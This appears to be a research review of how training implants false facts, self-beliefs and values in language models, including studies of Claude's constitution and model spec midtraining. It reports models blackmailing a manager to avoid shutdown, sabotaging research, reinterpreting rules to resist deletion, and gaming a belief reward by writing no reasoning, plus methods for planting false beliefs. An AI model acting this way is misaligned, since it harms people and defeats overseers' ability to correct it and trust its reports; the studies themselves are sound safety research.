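Direct editing worked worst, often changing one association without changing what followed from it. Prompting and training on documents both led models to use the false claims in related tasks, except for the egregious claims, and the two methods could produce almost identical answers. One claim was that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios. When a user asked whether a master's degree in finance should require psychology courses, the prompted model and the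 document-trained model both recommended them and cited the same invented research.

Document-trained models held to their claims more firmly under pressure than prompted models did. Prompted models often abandoned a claim when told to reason from first principles or when an opponent pointed out contradictions. The same instruction lowered belief only slightly in document-trained models, and in debate they often tried to persuade the opponent with details from the invented background. The main exceptions were egregious claims. For example, a model trained to believe the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it.

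Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken belief in the claims either. The researchers implanted six of them in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and extended its reasoning to as much as 1,200 tokens. In one case the model noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. Models reversed their initial position in at most 10 per cent of cases. The researchers suspect that training in reasoning does not reward a model for questioning its own beliefs. If so, a model can reason at length and still keep a claim without seriously examining it.

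### Training a model to pretend

A document-trained model might only have learned to pretend that a claim is true. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, so the document-trained models were apparently not just pretending.

They then tried to make the documents less convincing by adding a warning at the top of each one that it was a synthetic text inserted to make models believe something false. A stronger version listed the untrue parts. Both warnings weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones, even though it could recognise the documents as false when asked directly.

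A different change did prevent belief. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt stated that the claims were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims. Placing the same instruction above documents was less effective. The researchers suggest that training on the conversations changed how the model plays a role but not how it answers when speaking truthfully. They did not look inside the model to confirm this, but the result shows that training can produce mere acceptance, since the model's weights had changed so that it asserted the claims, but only when a prompt told it to pretend.

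### What a truth probe can miss

The standard probe did not distinguish prompted models from those trained on documents. In both, it classified the new claim as true and the old fact as false for most claims rated less than egregious. A prompted model could therefore pass the probe and still drop the claim when challenged. The probe may detect what the model is currently treating as true, which for a well-prompted model is whatever its prompt asserts.

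Slocum and colleagues therefore built a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not implanted for comparison. They trained a new probe on all but one of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The probe could use any direction in the model's activations that separated falsehoods from truths. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods. Among those implanted by training on documents, however, it missed all the ones about events after the model's training data ends and three of the five about earlier events.

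The model may believe a falsehood even when this probe flags it, because the probe may be detecting where the belief came from rather than whether the model doubts it. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked. The implanted true claims control for some of this, since they came from the same kind of document.

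### A model trained to believe its prompt

Document training requires a separate run for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model, mainly Qwen3-8B, to believe any fact placed in a marked slot in its system prompt. They trained it on examples with a fact in the slot, followed by a document written as if that fact were true. They included some true facts so that the model would not learn to associate the slot with falsehood. They also mixed in ordinary questions with the slot empty or filled with something irrelevant.

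The aim was for the model to use the fact as its own knowledge, so a response counted as belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning. The original Qwen3-8B nearly always failed this test in related tasks. If the slot contained the claim that Apple was founded in 1995, the model might calculate the company's age from that date, but it would add that it was relying on the facts provided. In a separate comparison on 80 facts, it went along with the prompt in 30 per cent of responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8 per cent of all responses.

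This is a clear case of acceptance. People cite encyclopedias they trust, so citing a source does not prove disbelief. But the original model also failed to stand by the facts. The researchers asked models whether a fact was accurate, then asked if they were sure, then told them that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model asserted the fact at the start and kept to it in about two of 320 conversations (0.6 per cent), with four conversations on each of 80 facts.

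After training, belief in facts that the model had never trained on rose with the number of facts in the training set. On simple questions it went from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. The rise was roughly logarithmic. Going from 100 facts to 10,000 is two tenfold increases, so each added about

(0.86 − 0.65) / 2 ≈ 0.1.

Each further gain of that size therefore takes ten times as many facts as the last. Belief also rose for claims from two public collections, but it started lower, so part of the success depended on the new facts resembling the training facts.

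The trained model kept to the fact in 47 per cent of the push-back conversations, far more often than the original, but training a model on documents about one particular fact gave stronger resistance. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts about 90 per cent of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20 per cent of the time. It had mostly learned to follow the slot more reliably. A more capable model may keep better track of where its information came from.

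The belief also disappears when the prompt is removed, because Sutradhar and Roger chose their training settings so that the model would return to its original answers with an empty slot. The trained model tends to treat whatever is in the slot as knowledge, but the individual facts are held in the context, not in the weights. The model can behave much as if it believed those facts while the prompt is there, but it does not keep them unless they are restated.

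### Reading "false" inside the model

To make the model cite its prompt less, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for acting on the fact without naming the source. The model then kept to the fact in more of the push-back conversations (55 per cent) and cited the prompt less on tasks it had not trained on. But the reward was almost the same as their main measure of belief, and they warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before. In one failed run, where training was set too fast, the model scored a perfect belief rate by writing almost no reasoning, which left nowhere to mention the prompt.

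They therefore looked for signs of disbelief in the model's activations. They used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates the activations at a middle layer into the words they make more likely in the model's later output. At each position in the text, they took the top ten words and counted those that meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Just after the original model read a false fact in the slot, the count averaged 0.534, compared with 0.007 after a true one. In the model trained on the slot, the averages were 0.013 after a false fact and 0.010 after a true one. A model trained on documents about one false fact averaged 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for false facts it had not trained on.

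So the trained model doesn't seem to represent a claim as false while saying it is true. But a low reading is weaker evidence of belief than it looks. When the researchers put other false statements in the system prompt outside the slot, the original model scored 1.74 and the trained models only about 0.3, so training had made the models less inclined to register falsehood there too. Before the reinforcement learning stage, the reading also failed to predict which facts the model would defend when a user objected (the correlation was 0.03), so a model can evidently show no sign of representing a claim as false and still give it up.

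Deeper belief in one falsehood also made models more credulous about unrelated ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.8 per cent of being real. The average was 34.3 per cent for models trained on documents about a single false fact and 11.6 per cent for the model trained on the slot. All the models still gave real things a high probability of being real.

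### From facts to values

A model told to reason from first principles about oven temperatures can fall back on what it knows about burnt cakes, but it has no comparable evidence against a value such as preferring tradition to novelty. Slocum and colleagues say they did not test normative beliefs. A value that contradicts the rest of a model's training may be the nearest parallel to a claim that contradicts basic knowledge. Earlier experiments fit this idea, since attempts to induce deception in models with assistant training mostly produced talk of transparency. But nobody has graded values by plausibility and measured how firmly models adopt each one.

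Beliefs about oneself are closer to values, because they involve judgement as well as description and affect what a person tries to do. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on six such beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. They drew on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. In that model, a single core belief about the self shapes how a person reacts to events, what they notice and remember, how they explain things, and whether they make an effort.

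For each belief, the researchers used about 343 short first-person replies to questions about everyday events, such as a late bus. The replies expressed the belief but almost never named it. The researchers trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on one belief's replies at a time. They then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. The researchers recorded which reply the model gave the highest probability.

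The analysis covered only kinds of question that the training had left out, such as how a person copes or explains an event. Before training, models chose each belief on an average of 16.7 per cent of items. Afterwards they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often. The change went beyond a general turn towards gloom or cheerfulness. When a model chose a reply with the same tone as its trained belief, negative or positive, the reply expressed that belief about half the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

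Some of the beliefs also affected behaviour. Models trained as worthless were 7 to 15 points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained as worthy. Models trained as incapable were more likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions, including ones they got right when that option was not offered. On questions that both versions of Qwen3-8B answered correctly, the version trained as incapable gave "I don't know" an average probability of 20.3 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for the version trained as capable. These figures compare models trained on opposite beliefs, so part of each gap may come from the positive training. Other predictions failed. Models with negative beliefs, for example, were less willing than those with positive ones to accept an unfavourable deal, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues had expected.

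Prompting produced many of the same effects as training. When the system prompt described the belief, with or without sample replies, each model's best prompt raised choices of that belief by 7 to 21 points. Prompts also reproduced 14 of 16 effects on behaviour. Both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B, where only training made the incapable version say "I don't know" more often or give up after being told it was wrong. As with the false facts, a view supplied in the prompt can affect behaviour in tasks that never mention it, so such behaviour is poor evidence that a model holds the view.

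A prompt stops having an effect once someone deletes it, but the effect of training partly remained. During training, a system prompt told the models that they were ordinary people talking with a counsellor. With no system prompt, or with one that called the model a helpful assistant, the shift kept 44 to 88 per cent of its size. The belief was evidently not confined to the role, unlike the false facts in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, which stayed within the explicit pretence. One difference is that nobody told these models that what they were saying was false.

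This is some evidence that short texts can give a model a lasting evaluative outlook, but Wu and colleagues did not test long conversations or contrary evidence, where prompted and document-trained beliefs had differed most. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral request "Say something", the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of the effect was therefore a preference for certain kinds of reply regardless of the situation. The effect of a value such as honesty should depend more on the situation, changing what a model says about a product's defect but making little difference to a poem about the sea.

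The form of the training text mattered as well. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the sentences as its own replies, it chose the trained belief 22.0 points more often. The increase was 16.5 points when the sentences were presented as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were presented as examples on a therapy worksheet. Models trained on Sam's thoughts also changed their judgments about themselves, though less than their judgments about Sam. If values behave the same way, training a model on stories about an honest person should make it somewhat more honest, but less so than training it on honest replies in its own voice.

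## Training models on the reasons behind their values

Developers have used written principles in training for several years, at first mainly to judge a model's answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. A model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a short principle and rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. A model then used the principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices replaced human ones in reinforcement learning. In 2024, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which trains a model on examples that reason through the developer's safety rules before answering. The training prompts leave the rules out, so the model must learn to recall them.

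In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that gives far more space to reasons than the previous one did. Fortune (2026) described the change as a move from a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, to teaching the model why it should act in certain ways. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out the rules itself. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, notes that some absolute prohibitions remain, including one on helping with bioweapons, and that Anthropic uses the document to produce training texts and rank responses.

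Claude's constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Willison also reports that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a text about its values in late 2025. The text was not in the system prompt, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the text in training. A model can evidently learn such a document well enough to recite it, but may still not act on the values it describes.

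When Anthropic announced the constitution, it said that explaining its reasons made good values more likely to develop in training. Most of the published evidence for this claim comes from two studies from May 2026, one by Anthropic's researchers and one from its fellowship programme.

### A test in which a model can prevent its own replacement

Both studies rely mainly on the agentic misalignment test, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published in 2025. It places a model in a simulated company as an agent, able to act through software tools such as an email account. In the best-known scenario, the model has a goal, such as serving American interests. It reads company emails showing that a manager called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model can let the shutdown go ahead or threaten to reveal the affair. The researchers tested 16 leading models from several developers.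 The news site The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4 drafted a blackmail email although nobody had told it to act maliciously.

The researchers caution that they built these scenarios to force a choice between failure and harm, whereas real work usually offers other options, such as raising an objection (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A model that resorts to blackmail in half of its trials would therefore not do so in half of its real jobs. The test is more useful for comparing training methods, because researchers can run the same scenarios on models that differ only in how they were trained.

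In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain and fix this behaviour in Claude. They tested the model in scenarios that tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and measured the misalignment rate, the percentage of trials in which it takes the harmful action. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had finished pretraining both models before the test became public, so neither could have been pretrained on descriptions of it.

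The researchers first considered whether some part of training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tool use. In the simulated company, Claude apparently treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI character might in fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, though the rate was still high under its own name.

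This account fits Shanahan's description of a chatbot as playing a role. Safety training had taught the model how the helpful assistant behaves in a chat, but the simulated company prompted the model to play a different character, or a version of the assistant that the training had barely shaped.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

The researchers first trained the model on situations very similar to those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then collected about 10,000 responses, roughly 30 million tokens, in which the AI did not act unethically. Training on these responses cut Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 per cent.

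Kutasov and colleagues then added an instruction to the system prompt while a model wrote its responses, and deleted the instruction before training. The most effective instruction described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception, and argues openly against rules it finds unjust while leaving the final decision to humans. Again they kept only responses that avoided the harmful action. Training on these responses reduced misalignment to about 3 per cent.

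Two published examples illustrate the difference. In one, produced without the extra instruction, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats learns that staff want it to sabotage a rival system. It refuses, but most of its answer is about how the rival threatens its goals. In the other, produced with the instruction, an AI could falsify performance data in a contest it considers unfair. It observes that this would be deceptive and decides to document the problem and object through proper channels. Both explanations appear in the visible answers because the researchers had turned off the models' private reasoning.

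The table shows the average misalignment rate across the three kinds of scenario.

| Training texts | Tokens, in millions | Misalignment, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22 |
| Right conduct in test-like scenarios | about 30 | 15 |
| Right conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

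The number of examples does not explain the larger improvement, because the results were similar when the researchers cut each set to exactly 8,000 responses and repeated some of the comparisons. But besides increasing the amount of reasoning, the temporary instruction told the model to be transparent and to defer to humans, so the better examples also showed a different attitude to authority. A model trained on them might avoid blackmail because it has learned to leave decisions about its shutdown to people, regardless of the reasons the examples give. A cleaner comparison would keep the attitude the same and remove only the sentences that justify it.

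### Advice to people facing dilemmas

A low misalignment rate after training on test-like scenarios may mean only that the model has learned to recognise the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for training examples that resembled the test as little as possible.

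The most successful training set consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. Attacks are coming faster than staff can handle them, but an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. The AI declines to name a threshold. It asks what went wrong in the earlier incident and suggests taking small, reversible measures automatically and immediately, but requiring human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service. The AI has no tools and is not under threat, and someone else makes the decision.

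Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misalignment as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The study's introduction gives the resulting misalignment rate as zero, but its detailed comparisons imply about 1 per cent. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour.

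This is good evidence that the effect reaches beyond the training examples, because the model learned from conversations about other people's choices and then made different choices of its own in a setting with tools and a threat to its existence. A sample response to the blackmail scenario shows how its reasoning changed. Before the training, models that chose blackmail often called it an ethical grey area and said their goal required it. Afterwards, the model considered five options, including telling the leadership about the affair, which it rejected as a misuse of private information. It accepted the shutdown, reasoning that the company's new leaders had a right to different priorities.

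The quality of the advice was critical. To produce it, the researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude invent a dilemma for each. Claude then drafted and revised the user's message, and wrote a reply under an instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Leaving out the revision of the user's message had no clear effect on the misalignment rate, which was 2 per cent. Leaving out the final rewrite raised the rate to 19 per cent, close to the 22 per cent of the model without extra training.

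Training a model on advice about dilemmas is not enough, even when the advice comes from a capable model told to follow the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the success of the finished dataset to the ethical reasoning it teaches. The rewriting may have added better reasons, but it may also have corrected bad recommendations or made the replies more consistent. No experiment in the study separates these effects. One way to do so would be to have Claude rewrite only the recommendations in one set of replies and only the justifications in another.

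### Documents and stories about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution through synthetic document training, using a method much like the one Slocum and colleagues used to teach models false facts. The documents included blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and some criticised the constitution. The researchers trained base models on these texts and then on a small set of ordinary chats so that the models could hold a conversation.

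The researchers added fictional stories because a narrator can describe what a character thinks before acting, which chat transcripts usually leave out. An early set of 14 million tokens portrayed AIs that followed the constitution, and it reduced misalignment even though the stories were not about blackmail. A later set of about 12,000 stories emphasised what the researchers called good mental health, such as setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

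With a large set of documents and an emphasis on positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The advice conversations reached a much lower rate with far fewer tokens, but the two results are not directly comparable because the advice experiments started from a finished assistant with a lower rate of misalignment and averaged over three kinds of scenario. In a separate comparison of documents, the blackmail rate was still falling as the set approached 350 million tokens.

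The researchers were not sure which features of the stories mattered, and they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well as the ones about mental health. If so, the stories may work mainly by changing what sort of character the model expects an AI to be, and the reasons given in them may add little.

A model could also memorise a constitution without acting on it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on different sets of documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values and resorted to blackmail less often. But the sets varied in size, and larger sets may have improved recall and conduct separately. In 2026, a Google DeepMind team tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Its first models trained on documents could name the traits the team wanted to teach but did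 not reliably show them in conversation.

Models trained on the documents also gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model has not fully adopted the character of Claude as its own. The difference persisted when they added chats in which the assistant's answers fitted the constitution, and it appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5.

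This gap resembles the difference between knowing about a value and holding it. A schoolchild can describe what a good citizen believes and still give a different opinion of her own. The gap may arise partly because documents about Claude are written in the third person. When Wu and colleagues presented sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam, their model's judgments of Sam similarly changed more than its judgments of itself. But neither answer is necessarily the model's real view. A better test is whether the model's behavior matches its answers about Claude or its answers about itself, and the study does not report that comparison.

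The documents' effect lasted through some further training. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution, and gave them all reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behavior. The three versions kept their advantage over the fourth. This training pushed the models in the same direction as the documents, so the result shows that later safety training does not remove the benefit. Training that rewarded the opposite behavior would be a harder test.

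Kutasov and colleagues found one improvement that didn't involve explaining reasons to the model. They took existing safety exercises, mostly harmful requests in a chat, and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were of no use for the requests, but misalignment in the test fell faster than with the original exercises alone. Some of the apparent benefit of giving reasons may therefore come from variety, because each new kind of text makes the model less likely to limit good conduct to ordinary chats.

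### Different values from the same examples

The clearest evidence that an explanation can change what a model learns comes from a small experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could come from valuing affordability, since the preferred cheeses are cheaper and easier to find, but they could equally come from a fondness for American things or simply a taste for certain cheeses.

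The researchers wrote two model specifications. One attributed the cheese preferences to valuing affordability, and the other to pro-American values. They turned each specification into a set of synthetic documents and trained a separate copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on each set. They call this stage model spec midtraining. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

The two models learned different values. The one trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper and more accessible things in areas the conversations didn't mention, such as art, transport and fashion. The one trained on documents about American values took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training four times with different random starting points. Models trained on the documents without the cheese conversations showed the intended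 value less strongly on new topics. Both the documents and the conversations therefore contributed.

Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of how this could work, although nobody has shown that training follows it. Suppose that after reading about affordability, a learner gives a probability of 0.18 to the assistant valuing affordability, 0.02 to its valuing American things, and 0.80 to its having no consistent preference. Suppose also that the cheese conversations are ten times as probable under either value as under no preference. Multiplying each probability by its relative likelihood gives 1.8, 0.2 and 0.8, which add up to 2.8. The new probabilities are

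1.8 / 2.8 ≈ 0.64, 0.2 / 2.8 ≈ 0.07 and 0.8 / 2.8 ≈ 0.29.

The conversations fit affordability and American values equally well, so affordability remains nine times as probable as American values after them, and only the reading makes one more probable than the other. But the conversations make it much more likely that the assistant has some value of this kind, which would explain why reading and examples together have a larger effect than reading alone. A fourth possibility, that the assistant just likes those cheeses, would fit the conversations as well as either value does. The reading has to make that possibility less plausible if the model is to learn anything broader.

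The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* also reports that the study's documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, rather than just mention the two together. In the cheese example, a document would need to state that the assistant prefers cream cheese because it is affordable. A document that merely described an assistant with both traits would not have the same effect. This is some of the best evidence in either study that the explanation itself matters, since documents without the explanatory link could cover the same subjects in similar vocabulary.

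The experiment used one fairly small model, and a preference for affordable art is easy to learn and requires no sacrifice from the model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) later found a similar effect in larger models that assigned crews to trading voyages, but a small share of examples favouring a different motive was enough to override it.

### Explanations before examples in the misalignment test

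Li and colleagues next asked whether the same two stages could prevent serious misconduct. They wrote a specification of how an AI should regard its survival and goals. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

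They trained two open models, each with 32 billion weights, on documents about this specification, then fine-tuned them on short conversations in which an assistant followed it. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies that had not been trained on the documents on conversations of this kind. Some of these conversations included worked reasoning, which made training on them similar to the first stage of deliberative alignment. The table gives the average misalignment rate as a percentage.

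| Model | Before training | Conversations with worked reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

Neither the documents alone nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. On both models, training on documents and then on conversations without worked reasoning also did better than training only on conversations with worked reasoning. The researchers see a practical advantage in leaving out the worked reasoning. Developers sometimes monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and this monitoring is more informative if they have not trained the model to produce reasoning that looks good.

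The advantage was much smaller for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen2.5-32B, and it disappeared with enough fine-tuning. Li and colleagues varied the number of training conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. On Qwen3-32B, models trained only on conversations with worked reasoning eventually caught up. Both methods brought misalignment close to zero, so the test can't show whether one would do better on something harder. These comparisons also used only one training run for each number of conversations, while the main experiment used four.

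Training on the documents first let models match the results of fine-tuning alone with 10 to 60 times fewer conversations, depending on the model and on whether the conversations included reasoning. This comparison doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents, which also take effort to generate and train on. The reduction is most useful to a developer who can easily produce text about a specification but finds good demonstrations hard to obtain.

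The specification also closely matched the test. The documents discussed fear of termination and the protection of one's goals, which the scenarios use to tempt a model. The models still had to apply what they had learned in an unfamiliar format, because the training conversations were short and involved no tools. In the experiments on Claude, by contrast, the constitution did not directly mention the test's dilemmas. The results for Qwen therefore show that training on a detailed discussion of one danger helps a model avoid that danger in practice, but they do not show whether it would also make the model more honest with customers.

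The Decoder reports that the models' reasoning also changed. Models that had not been trained on the documents often justified harm by appealing to urgency or playing down its consequences, while those that had been trained on them accepted their impermanence and noted that they might be biased towards self-preservation. This reasoning echoes the specification, so on its own it could be imitation. The fall in harmful actions is stronger evidence against imitation, because a model could easily have repeated the ideas about impermanence and still sent the blackmail email.

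### Bare rules, explained rules and more detailed rules

Developers disagree about whether a specification should rely on clear rules or on values that a model applies with judgement. To test this, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications that shared the same five rules. The first stated only the rules and what they required. The second also explained the values and motives behind each rule. The third split each rule into many more specific ones and was as long as the second. They used the same number of training tokens for each, so a specification could not do better merely because the model had read more about it.

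Explained rules and more detailed rules both reduced misalignment compared with bare rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. In an example from The Decoder, a model argues that its own deletion is an irreversible action, which one of its rules is supposed to prevent, so it can present blackmail as obeying the rule.

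On Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20 per cent with bare rules to 12 per cent with more detailed rules and 2 per cent with explanations. On Qwen3-32B, the corresponding figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. Explanations therefore reduced misuse much more than detailed rules did on Qwen2.5-32B, but only slightly more on Qwen3-32B.

Explanations plausibly help with this problem in particular. A rule against irreversible actions does not specify whether shutting down an AI counts. If the model has also learned that the rule exists so that people can correct mistakes, including an AI's, then using the rule to resist a shutdown would defeat its purpose. A more specific rule could settle the same case by exempting AI shutdowns, but its author would have to think of the case beforehand.

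The Decoder notes that concrete guidance worked better than a general principle such as behaving like an ethical human. This is consistent with the findings on explained rules, where the explanations were attached to particular requirements. The results support explaining the purposes of rules, but they don't support replacing the rules with purposes.

### Teaching by reasons, or training on texts that contain them

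Training on a text can change a model whether or not the text's argument is sound, whereas a person who is taught with reasons can examine them and reject bad ones.

Training a model on the reasons behind its values is closer to upbringing than to persuasion, as the cheese experiment illustrates. Each model was trained on one of two quite different explanations for preferring cream cheese, affordability or loyalty to American products, and adopted the value that explanation described. No model was given both explanations, so none compared them and chose the better one. A developer with harmful aims could presumably use the same method to supply a harmful justification.

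Still, the content of an explanation can matter even if the model never judges its merits. An example shows what to do in one case, and an explanation indicates which other cases should be treated the same way. This interpretation would explain why the behaviour needs to be presented as a consequence of the value, and why policy misuse was less frequent when the model had learned what the rules were for.

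Some results suggest a less interesting explanation, that models improve after reading almost anything about AI misconduct. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, Korbak and colleagues trained copies of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents each. One copy read about AIs that behaved well and another read about AIs that behaved badly. These documents also described why the AI had avoided the alternative. A third copy read neither kind. All three then received reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

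On a version of the blackmail scenario, the copy that had read about good conduct did best, but the copy that had read about misconduct also did better than the one that had read neither. On questions about concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about misconduct did better than the one that had read about good conduct. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment in general more salient to the model. Some of the improvement in studies that did not test documents about misconduct could have the same cause.

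This does not overturn the findings about Claude and Qwen. OpenAI used one collection of fictional scenarios, without a specification of how its own model should behave or conversations that put one into practice. Li and colleagues found that documents alone worked much less well than documents combined with conversations, so a weak result from documents alone is roughly what one would expect from their findings. The comparison does show why a study of reasons needs a control group trained on text about the same subject without the reasons.

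Google DeepMind's trial on Gemini 3 Flash provides some support from another developer. The team wrote documents describing Gemini as having certain traits, followed by conversations in which Gemini showed those traits. It then tested the model on harder tasks, including the agentic misalignment test and long conversations with a simulated client who held delusions. The conversations improved results on all the safety tests, and the documents improved results on most. The team spent many weeks getting the documents to work at all, and early versions badly damaged the model's general abilities.

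A model can learn a behaviour without learning the reason for it. One team wanted its model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was sensible, but so many contained a clarifying question that the model began to ask for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?". The team suspects that it helps to explain when a trait should give way to something else, but did not test this separately.

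The strongest evidence for training on reasons comes from researchers with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic tested a method that supports its approach to writing a constitution, using its own models, its own training data and mostly its own measures. Outside researchers cannot fully replicate the work on Claude. Li and colleagues' work is easier to check because they used open models and published their code and data, though it also came out of an Anthropic programme. Both studies report unfavourable results, such as the gap between "Claude" and "you" and the point at which ordinary fine-tuning caught up, which makes selective reporting a less likely explanation for the favourable ones.

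Both also depend on a small number of artificial situations. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Claude could take harmful actions in circumstances their tests don't cover. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found other kinds of failures in later models from several developers, including Anthropic. A score of zero on the original scenarios therefore means that a model no longer fails in those particular ways, but it is weaker evidence about what the model values.

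No experiment in these studies compares good reasons with bad ones. Researchers could write two sets of documents, equal in length and detail, that recommend the same honest conduct. One set would explain that people need accurate information to make their own decisions. The other would give a poor reason, such as that honest answers are usually shorter. The researchers would train one model on each set, fine-tune both on the same conversations, and test them where honesty requires a long and unwelcome explanation. If both models were equally honest, the quality of the reasons would seem to make no difference. If the model given the good reason were more honest, the content of that reason would have helped it recognise what honesty required in a case that neither model had seen.

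## Whether explained values survive training that contradicts them

In the experiments on Claude and Qwen, most of the later training pushed the models in the same direction as the documents, but developers can't count on that. Later training often rewards results, such as a program that passes its tests, and a model may earn the reward by doing something its constitution forbids. A few bad demonstrations in a large fine-tuning set can also contradict the constitution without anyone noticing. Two studies from 2026 taught models a set of rules and then trained them against those rules.

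### Choosing a crew by charter or by price

Baines and colleagues invented a trading world in which an AI dispatcher assigns voyages to crews. The dispatcher can follow a charter or maximise profit. The charter is loosely egalitarian and never mentions money. Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a voyage if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any speciality the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules settle ties. A dispatcher that maximises profit picks the crew with the lowest quote, because the payment for each voyage is fixed.

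In one example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest has skill 5. It charges 40 coins to mobilise, 20 per sailor per day, and 65 for its speciality, which makes

40 + (20 × 3 × 5) + 65 = 405.

The next cheapest crew, Uvara, charges 510 coins and has only skill 2. Kest is both the cheapest crew and the only one that qualifies, so we can't tell from the choice of Kest whether the dispatcher is following the charter or maximising profit. If Kest charged 200 coins more, the charter would still require Kest, but a profit-maximiser would choose Uvara and save 95 coins.

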